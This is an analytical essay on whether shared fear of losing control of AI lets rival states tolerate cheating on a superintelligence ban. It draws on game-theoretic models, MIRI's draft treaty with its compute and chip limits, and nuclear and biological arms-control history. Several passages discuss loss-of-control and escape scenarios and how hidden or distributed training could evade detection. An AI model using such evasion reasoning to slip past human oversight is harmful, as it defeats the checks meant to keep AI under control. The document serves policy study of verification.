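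*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and replies with a model much like the one above, in which a state no longer gains by cheating on another that holds back once the chance of doom exceeds *A*/(*A* + *C*). This threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if doom is just as bad as winning is good.

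The loss from being beaten, *L*, does not appear in this formula. The post correctly infers that Ash's worry about losing can never turn the race back into a prisoner's dilemma, but *L* does affect the breaking point. At *p* = 0.3, raising *L* from 60 to 100 lowers the breaking point from 59 to 35 per cent. A government that is terrified of losing may not want to cheat on a rival that complies, but still need much more evidence that the rival is complying. Ash overstates how much fear of doom it takes to remove the temptation to cheat, but he identifies a good reason for strict verification.

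The post's model also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, because it could prevent or defeat any later one. A second project then adds no danger, so a state has less reason to stay out once its rival is building. With *L* back at 60 and *p* at 0.3, this assumption lowers the breaking point to 36 per cent. Replying to a comment on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the author agrees that holding back could be best whatever the rival does if the loser's system could also cause doom.

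Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and hurrying at the expense of safety. Somebody builds AGI either way. If either country hurries, both suffer the same loss from the added risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that hurrying raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, and that being first is worth 80 more than being second. A country that hurries against a cautious rival then gains 16, minus the shared loss. If that loss is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 16, both can safely stay cautious, provided each trusts the other.

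Once one country hurries, both bear the shared cost anyway, so the other might as well hurry too. Abraham and colleagues' formulas imply that a cautious country's breaking point is 20 per cent if the shared cost is 20, 60 per cent if it is 40, and 90 per cent if it is 160. In this model, as in the earlier one, a frightened country is more tolerant. Abraham and colleagues still conclude that verification is necessary, because in every version of their game a country wants to hurry if it believes its rival is hurrying.

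They also let countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, until AGI arrives and the game ends. Suppose that hurrying is worth 10 more than caution in the round when AGI arrives, while caution is worth 2 more in every other round. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, caution is better on average (1.8 against 1). At 20 per cent, hurrying is better (2 against 1.6). An agreement that needs little policing while AGI seems distant could need much more when it seems close. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) instead adds risks that accumulate over time, which could give states a reason to cooperate.

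### A leader and a follower

The United States and China may not be equally likely to win a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that may differ in capability. Each can race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system completely safe. A state that pauses slows down but can still win. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1.

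Suppose two equal states compete in a winner-take-all contest that the more capable side usually wins. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner is less certain, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so restraint becomes easier.

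Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win nine times out of ten if both raced or both paused. If a catastrophe carries a penalty of 2, the leader does best to pause even though the follower is racing, because the leader would still win about two-thirds of the time. The follower does best to race, because racing is its only real chance of overtaking the leader. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

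Both states assign the same harm to a catastrophe here, but only the leader pauses. The leader is tolerant in the fullest sense, since it would still choose to pause if it knew about the violation. But its tolerance depends on its lead as well as its fear. A state that is behind would have to fear catastrophe considerably more than the leader does before the leader could rely on fear alone to restrain it. In this example, the follower pauses only if the harm from a catastrophe is above about 3.7.

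Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly recognize how damaging it would be to lose control of AI. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration, President Biden's executive order and the new AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. They do not mention that the United States retreated from safety language in 2025, so their evidence for a steady trend is weaker than it looks.

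### When only one side is afraid

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks, and Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of a catastrophe as a fact that both countries know. Both groups leave cases where the countries disagree on these points to future work, but such disagreement could easily determine whether an agreement survives.

In the earlier model with *A* = 20, *L* = 60 and *C* = 100, one government might put *p* at 0.3 while the other puts it at 0.05. The second would then expect to gain 14 by cheating, however much the first fears the technology. If the first knows what the second believes, it should expect cheating and build as well for fear of losing, even though it thinks that two projects would carry a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe.

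Inspectors could still preserve such an agreement, but only by deterring the less frightened government. If discovery cancels the gain and the penalty is 30, they would need to detect more than 40 per cent of violations to deter a government with no fear of losing control, more than 32 per cent for one that puts *p* at 0.05, and more than 21 per cent for one that puts *p* at 0.1. So even a fear too weak to prevent cheating by itself can make the inspectors' job easier, provided it is felt by the government that might cheat.

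Each government also has to judge what the other believes. A Chinese official who took Trump's talk of a "hoax" literally would have expected the United States to cheat whenever it could. Even if very worried in private about loss of control, the official might have advised China to cheat too. Two governments that both fear losing control could end up racing if they hide that fear from each other. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the two countries to establish common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

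### Leaders who are afraid of the wrong thing

Governments may agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whose. Suppose each trusts its own engineers and puts the chance of losing control at 0.05 for its own system and 0.3 for its rival's. Each expects to gain 14 by cheating alone, to lose 72 if only the other cheats, and to lose about 47 if both cheat. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both sincerely believe that uncontrolled AI is a grave danger.

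Anyone who thinks mainly of the other country's recklessness can fear loss of control and still want to race. Bessent, for instance, combined his talk of human command with a warning about dangerous Chinese models, though his remarks do not show how likely he thinks an American accident is.

Leaders may also see defeat as being as bad as extinction, or worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials who think this way would accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. In the model with *p* = 0.3, treating defeat as equal to catastrophe lowers the breaking point to 35 per cent. If defeat is 1.5 times as bad as catastrophe (*L* = 150), the breaking point falls to about 23 per cent.

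Katzke and Futerman assume that a state ranks being at an adversary's mercy among the worst outcomes, alongside human extinction. This assumption explains why a state would want to prevent a race, but it is awkward for them because it also makes the state more afraid of holding back alone, and so less willing to tolerate cheating.

The danger of concentrated power may not restrain leaders much either. Citizens have good reason to fear a government that could ignore courts and elections, but the person who would control the superintelligence might be attracted by that power. A comment on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* suggests another private motive, the hope that superintelligence would let a leader escape ageing and live almost indefinitely. Either motive would raise *A*. If *A* rose to 100, cheating on a rival that complied would be worthwhile until *p* reached 50 per cent, which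 is Ash's figure.

### Whether a cheat could stay hidden

The danger of war depends on the rival finding out. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understood how dangerous a race was, the prospect of war might be enough to enforce a ban. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is more skeptical, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine attacking a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless research. It still says a state might risk war if it could see a rival's AI improving itself very rapidly.

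Katzke and Futerman's case for relaxed verification rests partly on the claim that cheating would be easy to detect. They argue that a superintelligence project using current methods would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices in chips would make discovery more likely, and states facing such high stakes would probably accept some risk to their secrets. At one point they say that neither state has reason to cheat, because the other would see it and cheat too.

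Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computation. Developers are already making progress on both. A state that could hide its project would avoid the danger of a pre-emptive attack, which is one reason building alone scores only 2 in their table. If secrecy raised that score to 8, a state's breaking point would fall from 89 to 67 per cent. If it raised the score above 10, each state would cheat whatever it believed about the other, and the two states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

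## The argument that shared fear makes cheating less tolerable

A frightened government may stay in an agreement despite strong suspicions of cheating, but each violation it fails to stop does it more harm. Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence therefore want much stricter verification than Katzke and Futerman do. They reason that one uncontrolled system could ruin every country beyond repair, so an agreement that stopped nineteen secret projects out of twenty would have failed.

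Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make this argument in their notes to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that a breakout, meaning a rush to build a superintelligence before anyone can intervene, "cannot be allowed to happen even once", whoever attempts it. They contrast their draft with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it, but the treaty probably still kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been. A ban on superintelligence with four such exceptions would not be even a partial success.

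This holds only for systems powerful enough to do irreversible harm. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the other disasters they associate with AI, such as wars and terrorist attacks. Even if inspectors miss a violation, catastrophe follows only if the secret project produces a superintelligence and its builders then fail to control it. The chance of both could be small for an early, clumsy attempt. But a government that wants to overlook such attempts has to tell them apart from dangerous ones, and nobody can yet predict with confidence what a training run will produce.

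### Detection before the model exists

Nitze's standard is to detect cheating in time to deny the other side the benefit of it. That offers no remedy once an AI system has escaped, because its builder has lost control of it too. Even a system that has not escaped is hard to eliminate once its training ends. A trained model is a set of files, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. An air strike can destroy the data centre that produced the model but not the copies the builder has stored elsewhere. Inspectors who arrive a week late may therefore be unable to do much, even if they can find out exactly what happened.

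Daley (2026) sets the same deadline in *Proving the Negative*, which imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Daley warns that discovering a prohibited run after the builder has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The agreement would therefore need checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that can start small, such as extra inspections.

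Daley's agreement is meant for two rivals who want to avoid surprises, so early detection matters even to governments that don't worry about losing control. But a government that fears only its rival can still make some use of late information, for instance by starting its own crash programme. That would only add to the danger of losing control.

### How the risk grows with the number of builders

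Suppose each possible builder has a 2 per cent chance of cheating undetected (an invented figure) and that the builders act independently. The chance that none of *n* builders does so is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Possible builders | Chance that at least one cheats undetected | Chance per builder that would keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
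| 2 | 4% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.1% |

Inspections good enough for two governments may therefore be inadequate for fifty laboratories. The chance of missing a violation also grows with time. Scher and colleagues think a ban might have to last for decades, and if the chance of a missed violation anywhere in the world is 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over twenty years is 33 per cent.

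A gap in the inspections that helps one builder cheat would probably help others, so real builders' chances of cheating undetected are not independent. This makes it less likely than the table suggests that at least one builder cheats undetected, but more likely that several do so at once.

Similar arithmetic can help the inspectors. In *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) calculate that inspectors who examine one chip in a thousand at random have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. Employees may also expose a secret project. If each of 200 employees has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 87 per cent. Large numbers therefore help the inspectors as long as a dangerous system takes a large organisation to build. Once many small groups could each build one, the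 number of groups helps the cheats instead.

A treaty that covers only the main rival leaves out most possible developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but restrained nobody else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Inspectors would therefore have to watch allies, private companies and states that never signed.

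### The institute's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition of as many states as possible. The treaty would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training and the number of chips anyone may keep unmonitored. It counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with exceptions for uses judged safe, such as medical technology |
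| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |
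| Research into more capable general AI, better AI chips, or training that inspectors could not see | Monitored or banned |

The upper limit on training is a hundred times lower than the reporting threshold in President Biden's order, and dozens of existing models exceed it, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) later extended the rule on clusters to those with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, to make it harder to spread illegal training over many small sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, published a month later, keeps the limits on training.

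Member states would have 120 days to register their clusters and move them into declared facilities. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would also enforce the limits on research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

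Nitze was prepared to overlook trivial violations, but the draft has no category for them. It presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. A member with credible evidence of such a project in any country could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, a military attack on the data centre. The other members would agree not to retaliate. A state could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

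Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model takes, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because inspectors would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive access. In August 2025 they thought that existing models could not do much to advance research towards superintelligence, so people could safely keep using them. That assumption looks less secure now that, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, developers have automated major parts of their own safety work.

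Inspectors must act faster when the hidden cluster is larger. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes, used efficiently, would take to reach the upper limit, and estimate how hard each would be to find.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
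| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

If the treaty's council orders a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site), the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. That would be soon enough for a cluster of 1,000 chips if somebody noticed it in the first week or so. A cluster of 10,000 chips might have almost finished its computation by then, so large clusters need continuous monitoring.

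The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could order a challenge inspection only if both agreed, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues say the council's powers reflect geopolitical realities, and they expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. But this veto is still a large gap in a treaty that aims to stop even the first violation.

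### How long a safety margin lasts

One objection is that these limits may be far below the level of danger. Developers have already trained many models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and none has caused a catastrophe. If a superintelligence takes at least 10²⁶ operations to train, a cheat who used 2 × 10²⁴ would break the treaty without endangering anyone. While that margin lasts, inspectors can miss small violations without risking a catastrophe.

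But the margin shrinks as developers learn to get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The next table is for a hypothetical case in which danger begins at 10²⁶ operations when the treaty takes effect, and somebody hides a cluster of 1,000 H100s.

| Years after the treaty takes effect | Operations needed for a dangerous system | Time the hidden cluster would need |
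|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 390 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 130 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 43 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 5 days |

At first, inspectors have about three years to find the cluster. By the fourth year they have two weeks, and by the fifth a developer could build a dangerous system without exceeding the limit, a danger Daley also points out. Some models also become more capable when they spend longer computing an answer, which requires no new training run.

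This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed yearly progress from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a hundredfold margin would last about 11 years instead of four. But progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Another jump of that size would reduce a hundredfold margin to fourteenfold, perhaps with little warning.

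Restrictions on research are also among the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

The treaty's officials could respond to progress by lowering the limits. The director of its technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. But inspectors would then have to look for smaller clusters. After three years of threefold progress a year, a single chip could do what 27 can do now, so the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip to give the same protection.

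*Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post introducing a paper on enforcement, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a training-run size below which it cannot be enforced. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' conference papers describes a simulation by Robi Rahman in which training spread over many small sites evaded every existing or proposed threshold, at a cost that a determined developer could bear. Rahman concludes that thresholds need support from chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

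### Whether strict limits drive members away

A treaty can also fail because it requires too much. Scher and colleagues admit that theirs would mean giving up the American lead in AI, forgoing useful technology, imposing costs on industry and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They judge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

Losing members could do more harm than lax inspections. Suppose there are ten possible builders and a lax treaty keeps all of them in, each with a 2 per cent chance of cheating undetected. The chance that at least one builds a forbidden system is 18 per cent. A stricter treaty cuts each member's chance of cheating undetected to 0.5 per cent but drives two builders out, and each outsider has a 20 per cent chance of building the system. The chance that at least one of the ten builds it rises to 39 per cent.

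MIRI replies that a coalition does not need every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Under the draft, outsiders could not buy AI chips from members, which would also give them a reason to join. If the ban cut each outsider's chance from 20 to 3 per cent, the total in the example would fall to about 10 per cent, well below the lax treaty's total. The case for strictness therefore depends heavily on how well the coalition could deny chips to outsiders. China is developing its own chip supply chain, so a coalition without China would have much less control.

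Governments could also introduce the limits gradually. Scher and colleagues outline a path that starts with declarations and secure communication channels and adds binding limits later. Barnett and Scher propose that states first build an "Off Switch" (the laws, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous AI development) and decide later whether to use it. Governments that doubt the danger of losing control of AI might still want an Off Switch to deal with terrorism or international instability. But if governments wait to agree to a halt, there might be more chips to find and less of a safety margin by the time they do.

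AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, finds that oversight in past arms control has often increased with the danger of the weapon, but not consistently. It considers reporting duties and agreed triggers for further action more feasible for AI than deep access to systems and training data.

Scher and colleagues also make compromises. If states destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues reject this option because they are optimistic about monitoring and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Although they think one breakout would be too many, they accept a somewhat greater chance of one in return for a treaty that states might sign.

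Taken literally, "even once" would rule out every treaty, since no inspection system detects every violation. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can present each hypothetical evasion as proof that it is unverifiable. A government also has to consider the risk it would face without the agreement. If an imperfect treaty leaves an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe and an open race carries a 60 per cent chance, the government should keep the treaty and try to fix its gaps.

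### Cheating as a gamble on a quick victory

A state that understands the danger might still cheat because it hopes to win before anyone can respond. Aarne and Petrie analyse this possibility in their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are secure processors like those Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose. These processors could either prove to other states what a chip has been doing or block forbidden calculations.

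In Aarne and Petrie's model, two equal states have an agreement, and if one cheats, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, while defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The expected value of cheating is then *W*(1 − *d*)*w*, so a state does better to comply as long as this is below 1.

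| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*d*) | Complying is better if the first cheat's chance of winning (*w*) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 71% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

If inspectors detect cheating immediately, the two states start the race almost level and *w* is close to 50 per cent. The longer the cheating goes unnoticed, the higher *w* rises. Aarne and Petrie consider the top row reasonable and think that hardware checks could probably keep *w* below 74 per cent. In the bottom row, even instant detection would not deter cheating.

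As in the earlier models, fear reduces the temptation to cheat, so inspectors can work more slowly and still deter a more frightened state. Aarne and Petrie misstate how much fear it takes to remove the temptation altogether. They put the threshold at *d* greater than 1/*W*, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*. The correct threshold is therefore 33 per cent rather than 67 when *W* is 1.5, and 67 per cent rather than 33 when *W* is 3, so they overstate the stability of agreements when the prize is large. They also acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered than destroyed, which can make a race more tempting than the model suggests.

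Aarne and Petrie worried most about a state that risks catastrophe for the chance of a decisive advantage. If governments thought that such a gamble could succeed before others reacted, an agreement that only detected violations would be unstable. But if chips reported what they were doing almost in real time, a cheating state might have only hours to complete its decisive move. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought it implausible that a state could do so that quickly. Even 100,000 H100s would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, according to Scher and colleagues' figures, though a state that already had a very capable model might need much less time.

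Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on detection alone would probably be more stable than one enforced by chips that refuse to run forbidden calculations, even though such chips would seem to suit a government that cannot tolerate a single violation. If one state found a flaw that unlocked its own chips, its rival's would stay locked and the cheat could build up a long lead. Under an agreement based on detection alone, the victim could abandon the limits as soon as it discovered the cheating.

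The prospect of that response may deter a rival, but it would not stop a dangerous project already under way. The sabotage and air strikes that MIRI's draft allows might stop it, but they could start a war if the cheating country had nuclear weapons.

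## Evidence from arms control and from experiments

Models can describe how fear might change a state's tolerance for cheating, but learning how governments behave requires evidence. Governments have lived since 1945 with weapons that could ruin every country, and researchers have created small versions of the problem by paying students to avoid a shared loss.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 many Americans expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in the next great war. The State Department asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how to prevent this. They first tried to design an inspection system but gave up. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they concluded that inspectors could not provide reasonable security while nations ran their own reactors, because a reactor that supplies power also produces plutonium for bombs. They thought that as long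 as nations competed, a ban on misusing reactors would only encourage secret evasion.

The consultants proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever they said the uranium was for. MIRI's draft treaty takes a similar approach to unauthorised training runs. The consultants also proposed that the authority do its own weapons research, since inspectors who fell behind the science would not recognise new ways to cheat.

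Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a harsher version in June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no great power should be able to veto it. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. But he presumed that nobody would start a war with only one bomb, so even this plan did not depend on catching every violation immediately.

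The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and punish their own violators. In December the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

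The Oppenheimer group's reasoning supports the view that fear makes governments demand more verification. The group thought the danger too great for ordinary inspections and asked for something close to world ownership of the nuclear industry. But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives reasons to doubt that fear explains the official American position. Many policymakers supported international control only weakly and expected to keep their monopoly on the bomb for years. A government that cared only about staying ahead could also have proposed Baruch's plan, which would have started with a survey of Soviet uranium and let the United States keep its bombs until a late stage. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States wanted to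 see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and does not seem to have feared an arms race. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies, after his foreign minister cabled that the Americans were criticising Soviet silence on the subject. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes this exchange, cautions that it does not show that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Andrei Gromyko, the former Soviet delegate, was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

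Inspectors would also have learned where Soviet atomic plants were, which could have helped the United States bomb them. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved them. The episode is therefore fair evidence that fear can raise the demand for verification, but weak evidence that this demand prevents agreement. Only one side was offering to act on the fear, and its sincerity was open to question.

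### The 1963 test ban

By the late 1950s people were also afraid of radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, cite a later government study that tentatively attributed more than 11,000 American deaths to fallout. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to war and made both more interested in a test ban.

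Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air fairly easily, but they could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. American officials first asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later lowered this to eight to ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. In April 1963, the United States and Britain formally proposed seven.

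The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections in December 1962 and considered any more to be spying. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose there were 100 unidentified tremors in a year, as the original American quota implied, and ten of them were secret tests. Inspectors who chose seven tremors at random would have a 53 per cent chance of visiting at least one test, compared with 27 per cent if they chose three. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but a state that needed only one secret test would be much harder to catch.

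Even so, Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and later events support this. According to an official history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), seismic methods improved so quickly that by July 1965 three inspections could detect as much as seven could have in 1963. The three inspections Khrushchev had once offered would now have given American experts what they had wanted, but the two sides still did not agree. Khrushchev had withdrawn the offer, and his successors maintained that no inspections were necessary.

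American officials also disagreed with each other. The agency believed that any tests the Soviets managed to hide would normally be small and unlikely to affect the military balance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that secret tests could shift the military balance in Moscow's favour. They saw little value in a few inspections, because an undetected test would not prompt a request for one. Both groups faced the same danger of nuclear war and had the same instruments, but they wanted different amounts of verification, largely because they disagreed about how much the Soviets would gain by cheating.

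The agency also suggested a treaty with no quota. A state that suspected a test could demand an inspection, and could leave the treaty if the other side refused. This would have relied on the suspected state's wish to preserve the agreement, which a shared fear might well strengthen. But it would have done nothing about tests that raised no suspicion.

The best-known argument for tolerating some cheating comes from Kennedy's June 1963 speech, *American University Commencement*. Kennedy (1963) admitted that no treaty could provide absolute security against deception, but said that a treaty could offer "far more security and far fewer risks" than an uncontrolled arms race if its enforcement was effective enough and it served its signers' interests. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had made the same comparison in private. Both men asked whether the country would be safer with an imperfect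 treaty or with none, not whether inspectors would catch every violation. Fear of catastrophe could make a government more tolerant of some cheating by leading it to make the same comparison.

Kennedy did not, however, apply the argument to a treaty with three inspections. In the same speech he insisted on "vital and responsible safeguards". The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that when Khrushchev withdrew his offer in Moscow on 15 July, the American and British negotiators agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no inspections. They left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, so that each side could monitor the other from outside without having to accept more undetected cheating.

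The treaty largely ended the superpowers' contribution to fallout, but it did much less to reduce the danger of war, since both countries kept developing weapons through routine underground tests. A similar bargain on AI might limit only training runs in data centres large enough for satellites to see. It would be easy to check but might leave most of the danger in place.

Fear was only one reason for the treaty. Kennedy also wanted to stop more countries, especially China, from getting nuclear weapons, and his advisers discussed possible joint action with Moscow against the Chinese programme. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, thought Khrushchev was mainly interested in isolating China within the communist world. The two superpowers may therefore have cooperated partly because they shared a rival.

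### The biological weapons ban

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons. He cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", much like warnings about AI. Three years later, governments agreed to ban such weapons everywhere, without inspections. If fear of such consequences led them to agree, it also made them very tolerant of undetected cheating.

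But Nixon's officials had also concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. A government that already has nuclear weapons may not worry much about a rival's hidden anthrax. It would then tolerate possible cheating because the rival would gain little from it, as with the trivial violations that Nitze was willing to overlook. We could infer little from this about how the government would treat a secret superintelligence.

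The weapons may not have been so useless. The National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* describes an arsenal that included anthrax and tularemia, which American doctrine treated as a deterrent against biological attack. Secret field trials had shown that such weapons could kill on a huge scale, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons, and that Nixon renounced them partly to mislead others into thinking they were hardly worth having. On this account, the United States had a selfish reason to want a ban, because it could do without biological weapons more easily than its weaker enemies.

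Inspections would also have been difficult whatever governments feared. Daley points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that inspectors might learn commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Governments later tried and failed to agree on a way to verify the ban, and Trump's 2025 proposal was meant to provide one.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly kept a large biological weapons programme, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. This is strong evidence that a common danger is not enough to make governments keep an agreement. Soviet leaders either thought they could control the weapons or considered the risk worth taking, and a government that trusted its own AI engineers could reason the same way.

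The treaty has nevertheless survived. The United States and Russia accuse each other of violating it, but neither has left. States can evidently remain in an agreement while strongly suspecting that a rival is cheating. But both countries have nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and it is hard to see what would protect either from a superintelligence that nobody could control.

### Inspections for countries without nuclear weapons

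In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, an AI researcher at ETH Zurich, draws a more encouraging lesson from nuclear history. Finke argues that governments signed nuclear treaties because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. As a result, they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they might otherwise have thought too expensive or an intrusion on their sovereignty. No international body had previously had this much control by voluntary agreement.

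Many countries accept the inspections, but Finke's only evidence that fear was the reason is two remarks by Kennedy. In one, he warned the United Nations that war could put an end to mankind. In the other, he estimated the chance of war over Cuba, an estimate that Katzke and Futerman also cite. Kennedy died almost five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and the treaty's inspection rules largely exempt the United States.

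Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty, although they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. If belief in the danger were enough to make a state accept inspectors, the United States and the Soviet Union should have been among the first to accept them everywhere, because they had come closest to nuclear war and had the most weapons to inspect.

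The countries that did accept full inspections had other reasons. They wanted help with nuclear power and assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, and some had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Fear of nuclear war may have contributed, but we cannot tell from the treaty how much. The treaty would be a closer precedent for a rule that the leading AI powers imposed on everyone else than for one that opened their own laboratories to inspectors.

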